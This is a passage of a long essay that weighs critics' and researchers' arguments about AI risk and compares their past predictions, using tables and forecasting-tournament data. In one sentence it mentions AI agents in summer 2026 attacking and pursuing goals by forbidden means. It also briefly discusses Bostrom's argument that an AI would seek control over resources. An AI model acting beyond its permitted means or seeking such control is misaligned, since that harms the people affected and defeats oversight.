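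In 2026 Palladium, a magazine outside the academic left, published a rival history, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. It begins by observing that for a century people have expected technology to destroy civilisation, through war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI, and it hasn't happened. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* distinguishes this fear from older millenarian religion, because millenarians expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, whereas the modern fear is of plain destruction by machines. It argues that the timing also counts against a religious origin. The Industrial Revolution produced no popular fear of this kind, although Europeans were then more religious. In the later nineteenth century, intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public hardly noticed. The fear became common only after the First World War, when writers suddenly began to worry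 that the next war would end civilisation.

If that is correct, the fear was partly a response to evidence. Weapons were becoming more destructive and continued to do so. Some writers between the wars foresaw the bombing of cities, though Palladium argues that they greatly overestimated its strategic effect. A public that responds to evidence may still exaggerate, which is a reason to give a popular fear less weight without dismissing it. Palladium also accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the trend.

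Films alone are not a good reason to fear AI. A film about an AI that works as its designers intended would be dull, so writers invent rebellious machines whether or not real ones would rebel. Grba (2025) argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* that such stories can supply metaphors for thought experiments but not reliable forecasts, and traces their influence on several generations of engineers. Moravec, for instance, first published his argument in the science fiction magazine *Analog*. Yet stories can suggest a forecast that later gains other support. Robert Goddard, who built the first liquid-fuelled rocket, said that H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* had inspired him. In the case of AI, the attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 are evidence about machines that pursue goals by forbidden means, which investigators found in records.

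Grba also objects directly to Bostrom, arguing that a program built to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its "ultimate purpose". This misses Bostrom's point that control over resources would help with almost any purpose. But the objection can be judged on its merits, so it is the sort that moves the dispute forward.

### How a community keeps a belief going

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton, studies how the AI safety community maintains itself. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds online forums and takes a job building language models. It then examines web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In 2022 the community received a great deal of money from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable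 arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange.

This process could produce agreement whether or not the belief is true. Suppose 1,000 students read *Superintelligence*, 100 find it convincing and only those 100 join the community. A newcomer will then meet only believers, although 900 of the 1,000 readers were unpersuaded. Isolation can make this worse. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* observes that AI safety escaped academia's baggage by building its own intellectual world, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths.

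So agreement inside the community is weak evidence, but there is also evidence from outside it. AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, whether or not they belong to the safety community, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was still 5% or more. The money can't be the whole explanation either. The Future Fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt in 2022, and Ahmed and colleagues report that the community was still thriving afterwards. They conclude that people need to understand this culture to evaluate its claims, but they don't say that the claims are false.

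### Two sides of one coin

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna focus more on the interests behind a belief than on its origins. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender repeats that "boosters" and "doomers" both think powerful AI is inevitable and differ only about how it will turn out. She adds that saying a system is so powerful that it will kill us all is "a way of saying it's very powerful". In their book on this subject, *The AI Con* (2025), she and Hanna also doubt the doomers' sincerity. As quoted by Eye, they would expect people who cared about humanity's future to work hard on cutting carbon emissions, but instead they see "a mad dash towards ever-larger models".

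An AI company that gains customers and investors by seeming powerful has a reason to call its product dangerous whether or not it is. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that investors who fund projects to safeguard humanity can present a gamble as a moral duty. *Whose Safety?* likewise describes how the threat of apocalypse spurs people to build the technology before anyone else does. A company's warning about its own product therefore deserves little weight as testimony, and test results and incident records are better evidence.

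The claim that fear of AI and hype about it are two sides of the same coin fits independent forecasters badly. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so he can't think it inevitable. The fear is also older than the industry. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts that in 1960, when nobody had an AI product to sell, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that "the dominance of the machine" was coming closer as machines became more capable.

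Some people have also given up money, or been willing to, in order to give their warnings. Coxon gave up his unvested shares in Anthropic, although he kept his equity in OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, expecting this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take his shares away. Their choices are strong evidence that they weren't marketing anything, but weaker evidence that their warnings were right.

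Geraci and Robinson describe the Panacea Society, whose members believed that the Garden of Eden had been in Bedford, an English market town. Wealthy widows and single women bought houses there to be near it. The members were clearly sincere, and the society kept growing richer from the estates of those who died.

### The critics' own origins

Critics have interests and traditions too. Bender and Hanna sell a book, academics gain standing if the public accepts that their discipline is the one to consult, and many of the critics have left-wing politics that make them suspicious of large companies anyway. Some have also suffered for their criticism. Google fired Gebru, while Torres, a former longtermist, has received death threats. Goldman says laypeople can consider experts' interests when judging whom to trust, but in this dispute interests don't favour either side by much.

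The critics' ideas also have origins that can be traced. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, links their talk of secular religion to theological arguments of the early and middle twentieth century about determinism and the thousand-year reign of Christ. Even if this history is accurate, it doesn't weaken the critics' complaints about vague definitions of AGI. Critics should expect futurists to make the same argument when futurist beliefs are traced to the Book of Revelation.

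An origin can also make a belief more credible. Hanna told KQED that the strongest criticism of AI comes from Black, brown, poor, queer and disabled people, and her examples are systems that fail them. Joy Buolamwini and Gebru showed that facial analysis software did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. People whose faces a system misreads are well placed to notice, and they would have little to report if it worked. But this advantage extends only to what they have experienced. A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, says that when someone objects that brains also work by learning associations, Bender and Hanna respond by calling the comparison racist. If that is a fair account, they did not answer the objection, since experience of faulty software can't settle how brains work.

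Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, criticises his fellow critics. He calls much of their work "criti-hype" because they accept the sellers' account of what a technology can do and merely replace the promised benefits with harms. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies his idea to fears about AI. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a further complaint he made in 2024, that many researchers publicly condemn the harm technology does but then study the latest "emerging" device, which few people use and which hasn't yet hurt anyone.

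Some of the genealogists are open to this charge in an unusual way. Torres writes that little of what is happening in AI makes sense outside the TESCREAL framework. This claim gives a small movement nearly as much historical importance as its members do, though Torres adds that Microsoft and Google also want profits. Bender and Hanna avoid this mistake by denying that the systems are as powerful as their makers say. But they risk the opposite mistake, because a critic who treats every claim that a system is powerful as a sales pitch will dismiss the true ones, as many did with the agents of 2026.

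Vinsel advises starting with the harms that people already suffer. That advice now covers language models, since millions of people work with them or lose work to them. It is less useful for judging a forecast of extinction, because that harm has to be studied before it happens.

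## Who has been right: predictions by critics and by researchers

Someone who can't follow either side's arguments can still compare their past predictions, as Goldman recommended. But it is easy to pick those predictions selectively, often without meaning to. People who think AI researchers exaggerate will remember the researchers' failed promises, while people who think critics are blind to progress will remember a critic's joke about a chatbot that couldn't add.

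### Which predictions to count

A fair count of correct predictions needs rules for which claims to include, set before anyone looks at the results. Each claim should have a date by which anyone could check it, unless it is a claim that no system of some kind can do a particular thing, which a single counterexample can refute. The claims should also have been widely discussed at the time, whether or not they proved correct.

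This rule excludes most of the dispute. In the 2023 passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, Pinker also complained that the case for existential risk "exponentiates our ignorance with each link" in its chain of reasoning. This may be a good objection, but no event could show it to be true or false. Hubinger's 10% is nearly as hard to score, because he thought people would most likely still be here in 2036, so their survival would not show he was wrong. Pinker accepts the rule. When he declined the debate with Alexander, he said bets should be about verifiable predictions, not about persuading an audience.

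Bold claims become famous more easily than cautious ones, so a list of famous predictions will probably make both critics and researchers look worse at predicting than they typically are.

### Simon, Dreyfus and the chess program

In a 1957 lecture, published the next year, Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. They had some reason for confidence, since their program Logic Theorist had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics.

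By 1968 no computer was close to the chess title or had proved an important new theorem. In 1996 a program by William McCune settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Both achievements took about four times as long as Simon and Newell had predicted. In 1965 Simon went further and forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but in 1985 they clearly could not.

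The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who taught at MIT, attacked this optimism in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a report he wrote for RAND in 1965. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had extracted mercury from what looked like dirt and so spent centuries expecting to make gold. In his view, quick early successes in AI had likewise led people to expect much more, and progress had then slowed. He expected it to stay slow because of an argument he drew from philosophers such as Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty. He argued that people don't get about in the world by consulting rules. They notice what matters in a situation without first listing everything in it, and a program made of explicit rules has no equivalent ability.

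Dreyfus used chess as an example, arguing that a strong player doesn't examine thousands of moves but sees that one part of the board is interesting and concentrates there. He pointed out that a ten-year-old novice had beaten the program that Newell and Simon helped to write, and that no program could yet play even amateur chess.

Researchers at MIT soon had a better program, Richard Greenblatt's Mac Hack. Seymour Papert, a mathematician in the university's AI group, arranged for Dreyfus to play it in 1967, and Dreyfus lost. A computing newsletter reported the result with pleasure. The following year Papert published a long rebuttal subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies", in which he dismissed about a third of Dreyfus's report as gossip and accused him of misquoting people. Dreyfus remembered that colleagues who worked on AI didn't dare to be seen having lunch with him.

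Dreyfus's loss to a chess program in 1967 showed less than people thought. His description of the programs of 1965 was accurate, so a newer program couldn't refute it, and he wasn't a strong player. Papert had a better argument, which was that a program doesn't have to solve a problem the way a person does. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and had nothing like a player's sense of which part of the board was interesting. Dreyfus was wrong about chess because he thought that a limit on how people could play was also a limit on how machines could.

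He was right about a larger matter, the limits of programs built from explicit rules. These did well on narrow problems in the 1970s and 1980s but failed when a case needed ordinary common sense. In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, Wright, who has written a book on AI and religion, tells Mounk that the people who expected formal rules to be the centre of AI have lost out. Neural networks, which learn from examples, won. Wright adds that the founders of the field were also wrong to think they would have to describe human thought precisely before a machine could reproduce it.

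Dreyfus was only partly right even here. In the 1990s he doubted that neural networks would learn to generalise as people do unless they had something like human bodies and needs. Language models have neither, yet they now generalise far better than his argument would suggest. He could still reply that they don't generalise as people do, but that claim is difficult to check.

Dreyfus's report contained no dates, so the rule excludes it from the count. It is still the best example of a critic from the humanities knowing something the researchers didn't and raising an objection that mattered to the engineering. He deserved an answer long before anyone could know whether he was right, and Papert at least gave him one.

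### A famous finding about experts that was a mistake

Simon's failures might suggest that expertise in AI does not help people forecast it. The usual evidence for this is a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years from the time they were writing. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, and writers have repeated this ever since.

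The finding was an error, as Armstrong and Sotala agreed. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data didn't divide the forecasters into experts and non-experts. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" and "non-expert authority" among the possible entries. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by what they did, it found that researchers working specifically on general AI, futurists and members of the public all expected general AI sooner than other AI researchers did.

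One would expect this if people who think general AI is close are more likely to choose to work on it. It also means ordinary AI researchers were the most cautious group. But the data only show when people thought human-level AI would arrive, not whether they were right, so readers can't use even the corrected version to decide whom to believe.

### Claims about language models

Bender and Koller's 2020 paper, best known for its octopus argument, reports two tests of GPT-2 in an appendix. In one, they gave the model the plea for help against a bear. In the other, they asked it to continue "Three plus five equals", and it failed. They said that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

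The claim was already out of date when Bender and Koller presented the paper that July. In late May, OpenAI had published its results for GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text. Given a few examples, GPT-3 answered all of OpenAI's two-digit addition questions correctly, though only about a tenth of the five-digit ones. This success is some evidence against Bender and Koller's view, because they had used the earlier failure to illustrate what such models can't do. They can still say that producing "eight" isn't the same as understanding addition.

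Two years later a group that included Pinker, Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued by email about whether larger models would keep improving. Aaronson writes in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that these four were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander predicted that the next models would avoid such mistakes, while Pinker guessed that they wouldn't.

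Alexander cites Pinker's doubts from 2023 as well as those from 2019. In 2023, Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". GPT-4 could add two and one, and later models solved much harder problems. Whether AI improved exponentially depends on the measure, but METR's time horizon grew exponentially, with a steady doubling time over several years.

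Alexander chose these statements to embarrass an opponent, so they aren't a fair sample of what Pinker has said about AI. The 2022 guess does meet the rule, since it was part of a well-known exchange and the next models settled it. Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect companies to release them so recklessly, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news item from September 2026 that relays a report by The Decoder. The second admission is also a criticism of the industry. Both mistaken expectations gave him reason to worry less about AI than the evidence now warrants.

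Marcus has been more willing than most critics to give dates. In January 2025 he predicted that nobody would build AGI that year, whereas Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any person by the end of 2025. Marcus was right by most people's definition of AGI, but Chen and colleagues argued in early 2026 that current systems already qualify. In 2022 he also offered Musk a bet on whether AI would manage three of five tasks by the end of 2029. The tasks included cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, understanding a film, and turning any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. AI already looks close to managing the mathematical task, but not the kitchen one.

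Researchers have made mistakes of the opposite kind. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The ten years ended in November 2026. Software now reads some kinds of scan very well, but American hospitals offered a record number of training places for radiologists in 2025 and still struggled to fill their posts. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

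Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former head of research at OpenAI, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September this was true of some teams, including some at Anthropic, but not of programming in general.

| Who | When | Claim | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | A computer will be chess champion within 10 years | Wrong; it happened in 1997 |
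| Simon and Newell | 1958 | A computer will prove an important new theorem within 10 years | Wrong; it took until the 1990s |
| Simon | 1965 | Machines will be able to do any human work within 20 years | Wrong |
| Hinton | 2016 | Deep learning will outdo radiologists in 5 years, perhaps 10 | Partly right about scans, wrong about the job |
| Bender and Koller | 2020 | No model trained only on text can complete "Three plus five equals" | Wrong within months |
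| Pinker | 2022 | Larger models won't get past GPT-3's simple mistakes | Wrong |
| Marcus | 2022 | AI won't manage three of five listed tasks by the end of 2029 | Not due |
| Marcus | January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Right on most definitions |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Wrong in general, right for some teams |

All the researchers in the table predicted dates that were too early. The critics mostly named limits that AI later passed, though Marcus did better when he predicted only that something wouldn't happen within a year. Nine claims are too few for percentages, and a different choice of nine famous claims would give a somewhat different table.

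### A good forecaster whom the rule leaves out

The table omits the prediction that futurists cite most, Daniel Kokotajlo's story "What 2026 Looks Like", published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo anticipated models that reason step by step in writing, American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and training runs costing $100 million. He also imagined that censorship and AI propaganda would split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, which has happened only to a limited extent.

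Williams (2026) argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that nobody should dismiss talk of superintelligence as charlatanry, and mentions that some of the people who believe in it have impressive forecasting records. He is surely right about Kokotajlo. But in 2021 few people had heard of Kokotajlo's story about 2026, and it became prominent largely because it proved accurate. Many other people wrote stories about 2026 that nobody rereads. If a thousand people each had a 1% chance of writing one as accurate as this by luck, about ten would succeed. The many specific details in Kokotajlo's story make luck an unlikely explanation, but his success is better evidence of his own skill than of the skill of futurists in general.

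In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu recalls that he reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, in 2022 and found them generally wrong and badly reasoned. He also criticises sceptics. He has complained since 2015 that people underestimate how many jobs AI could take over, and his rule of thumb is that people who call something impossible when it is already happening are probably wrong.

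Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2027*, isn't due yet. Pinker notes with some irony that 2027 is only weeks away and that Kokotajlo and his co-authors called it their most likely year, although their median dates were later. But he is unfair to suggest that they expected doomsday then. They meant the most likely year for AI that outperforms the best human programmers and researchers, and the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. A check at the end of 2027 will show whether such an AI has arrived, but not whether it would go on to kill anyone.

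Some sceptics have changed sides because of this record. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls going to a conference of effective altruists in 2015, expecting to hear about charities that prevent malaria, and finding people worrying about AI. He criticised them in an article for Vox, but now says he was wrong. Velikov summarises the essay in a piece also called *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, and praises Matthews as a journalist with no incentive to recant. This overlooks Matthews's current job at the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety research. His reasons may be good anyway. He still doesn't expect the economy to grow by 30% a year, as some futurists do, but he thinks their odd predictions deserve a sceptical hearing instead of a dismissal.

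### The forecasting tournament

A forecasting tournament avoids selective recall of predictions because everyone answers the same questions and the organisers keep all the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes one that ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear weapons. The 169 participants forecast alone, then discussed their answers in teams. They competed for rewards for accuracy and for persuading others.

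Their median estimates for 2100 differed greatly. "Extinction" here means fewer than 5,000 people are left alive, and "catastrophe" means at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The 0.38% that The Irish Times contrasted with more alarming figures therefore came only from the superforecasters. AI specialists' estimate was about eight times as high.

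Months of discussion hardly moved either group. The institute then tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and asked them to spend weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for the questions behind their disagreement. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included very bad outcomes short of extinction, the medians were closer, at about 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how soon powerful AI will come and how fast it will change things, rather than whether it could ever be dangerous.

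This tournament came closer to meeting Longino's conditions for criticism than anything else in the dispute, and the participants still didn't agree. So neither critics nor forecasters can infer that the other side hasn't listened just because it hasn't changed its mind.

### What happened to the questions

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, including four about how well AI would do on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to what happened.

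| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each question shows how strongly the outcome favours the experts. If the four questions were independent, the combined result would be

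(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65,

so somebody who had trusted the two groups equally on AI should now think the experts 65 times as likely to have had the better view. But the questions weren't independent. Models improved faster than people expected, and that one fact probably explains most of all four results. The evidence is worth little more than a single question, which would favour the experts by between two and four to one.

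The experts' lead also disappears outside AI. Both groups expected more progress in climate technology than there was, and the experts overestimated it more. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from the technologies in their own field, and this happened to make them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

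Over all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them in about the bottom 3% of participants. This suggests that knowledge matters, but not only knowledge of the particular subject. The superforecasters were outsiders on most questions, and their general skill made up for it.

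Individual participants, however expert, were no more accurate than two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Still, a method like extending the trend also worked for Alexander, who assumed in 2022 that each new GPT model would be better than the last. The median of many people's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it was no more accurate than extending the trend.

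The organisers had hoped to learn whose estimates of extinction to trust by seeing who did best on the short-term questions. But the most accurate quarter of participants were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others, so a good record on questions about mathematics tests doesn't yet help anyone choose between 0.38% and 3%. The wider reason, according to Sarma and colleagues, is that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against. They also point out that the median date for high-level machine intelligence in AI researchers' own survey moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. Such a large change in one year means that the 2022 estimate was not reliable.

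### Proofs and office work in late 2026

The futurists' clearest successes came in mathematics in the autumn of 2026. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #189* that in October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the 500 most prominent open problems in mathematics, using an average budget of three hours of its most expensive computing per question. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed the next month. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi in *AI #196*. Simon's 1958 forecast about an important theorem has now come true many times, though more than half a century late.

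Nearly everyone underestimated how soon AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at about 2%. Critics who had said that language models only rearrange text they have seen were further off, since nobody had written these proofs before.

In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met the standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work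 by people.

Two of the Claude models did match an outside contractor in analysing a data centre, and 82% is a high score against a demanding standard. The test covers one small organisation, whose staff were marking the kind of work they do themselves and may have been harsh. But it gives good support to the critics' argument about validity. Two models that ordinary benchmarks can't distinguish were 17 points apart on this test, so the benchmarks were missing something that matters to an employer.

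A proof is also easier to check than a research report. A model that searches for proofs in Lean can try thousands of ideas and learn at once which steps are valid. It gets no such feedback when it writes a report that buries the finding its reader most needed. This would explain why AI did so much better at the Riemann hypothesis than at writing reports, even though people find the Riemann hypothesis far harder.

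Evidence about jobs is mixed too. When *AI 2027* came out in 2025, Marcus objected in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that it didn't discuss how modest the effect of generative AI on employment and measured productivity had been so far. That was a fair description of the effect at the time. By August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford had found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and noted that young people were also losing ground in jobs with little exposure to AI. Overall unemployment in the United States was 4.0% in November 2026. Predictions of mass unemployment by now would have been wrong, as would predictions of no effect at all.

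### What each side forecasts well

AI researchers and the forecasters who follow them closely have been most accurate at predicting whether the next models will pass a test that today's models fail. The domain experts beat the superforecasters on all four AI questions in the tournament, and Alexander beat Pinker on the trophies. In these cases, people who looked could already see the trend, and the forecast didn't depend on how anyone outside a laboratory would behave.

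Researchers' worst predictions have been about when a machine's ability would change an occupation. Hinton was nearly right about what software could detect in a scan but wrong that it would replace radiologists. Amodei made the same mistake and was early by an unknown margin, because companies don't all reorganize their work in six months. Historians and economists who expect new technology to spread slowly have a better record on this question, with the important exception of programming.

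Simon's mistake was different, because the machines themselves weren't ready. He took success on small, tidy problems as a sign that large, messy ones would soon be solved, the inference Dreyfus attacked. People who extend METR's curve to whole jobs make a similar inference today, though with much more data than Simon had.

Critics have done well when they explained why a result didn't show what people took it to show. Dreyfus did this with Logic Theorist, and critics of benchmarks were doing it before Epoch's tests. These are claims about the present, and a person can make them by reading carefully and knowing what the words mean. They have done badly when they went from explaining why current systems fail to predicting that later systems would fail too. GPT-2's inability to complete "Three plus five equals" seemed to result from how it worked, but a bigger version that worked in much the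 same way could do it.

Dreyfus's record suggests that such forecasts are safer when they concern a particular method than when they concern what machines could ever do. He was right that writing down the rules would not get far enough, but wrong about what machines could ever do at chess. A linguist today could forecast with some confidence that models will keep failing at something as long as developers train them in a particular way, but she should be much less confident that developers will keep training them that way.

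The tournament's next group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether AGI will exist by then. Because there is no agreed test for AGI, the designers chose a philosopher, Nick Bostrom, to decide. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will say it exists, and the domain experts gave 9%.
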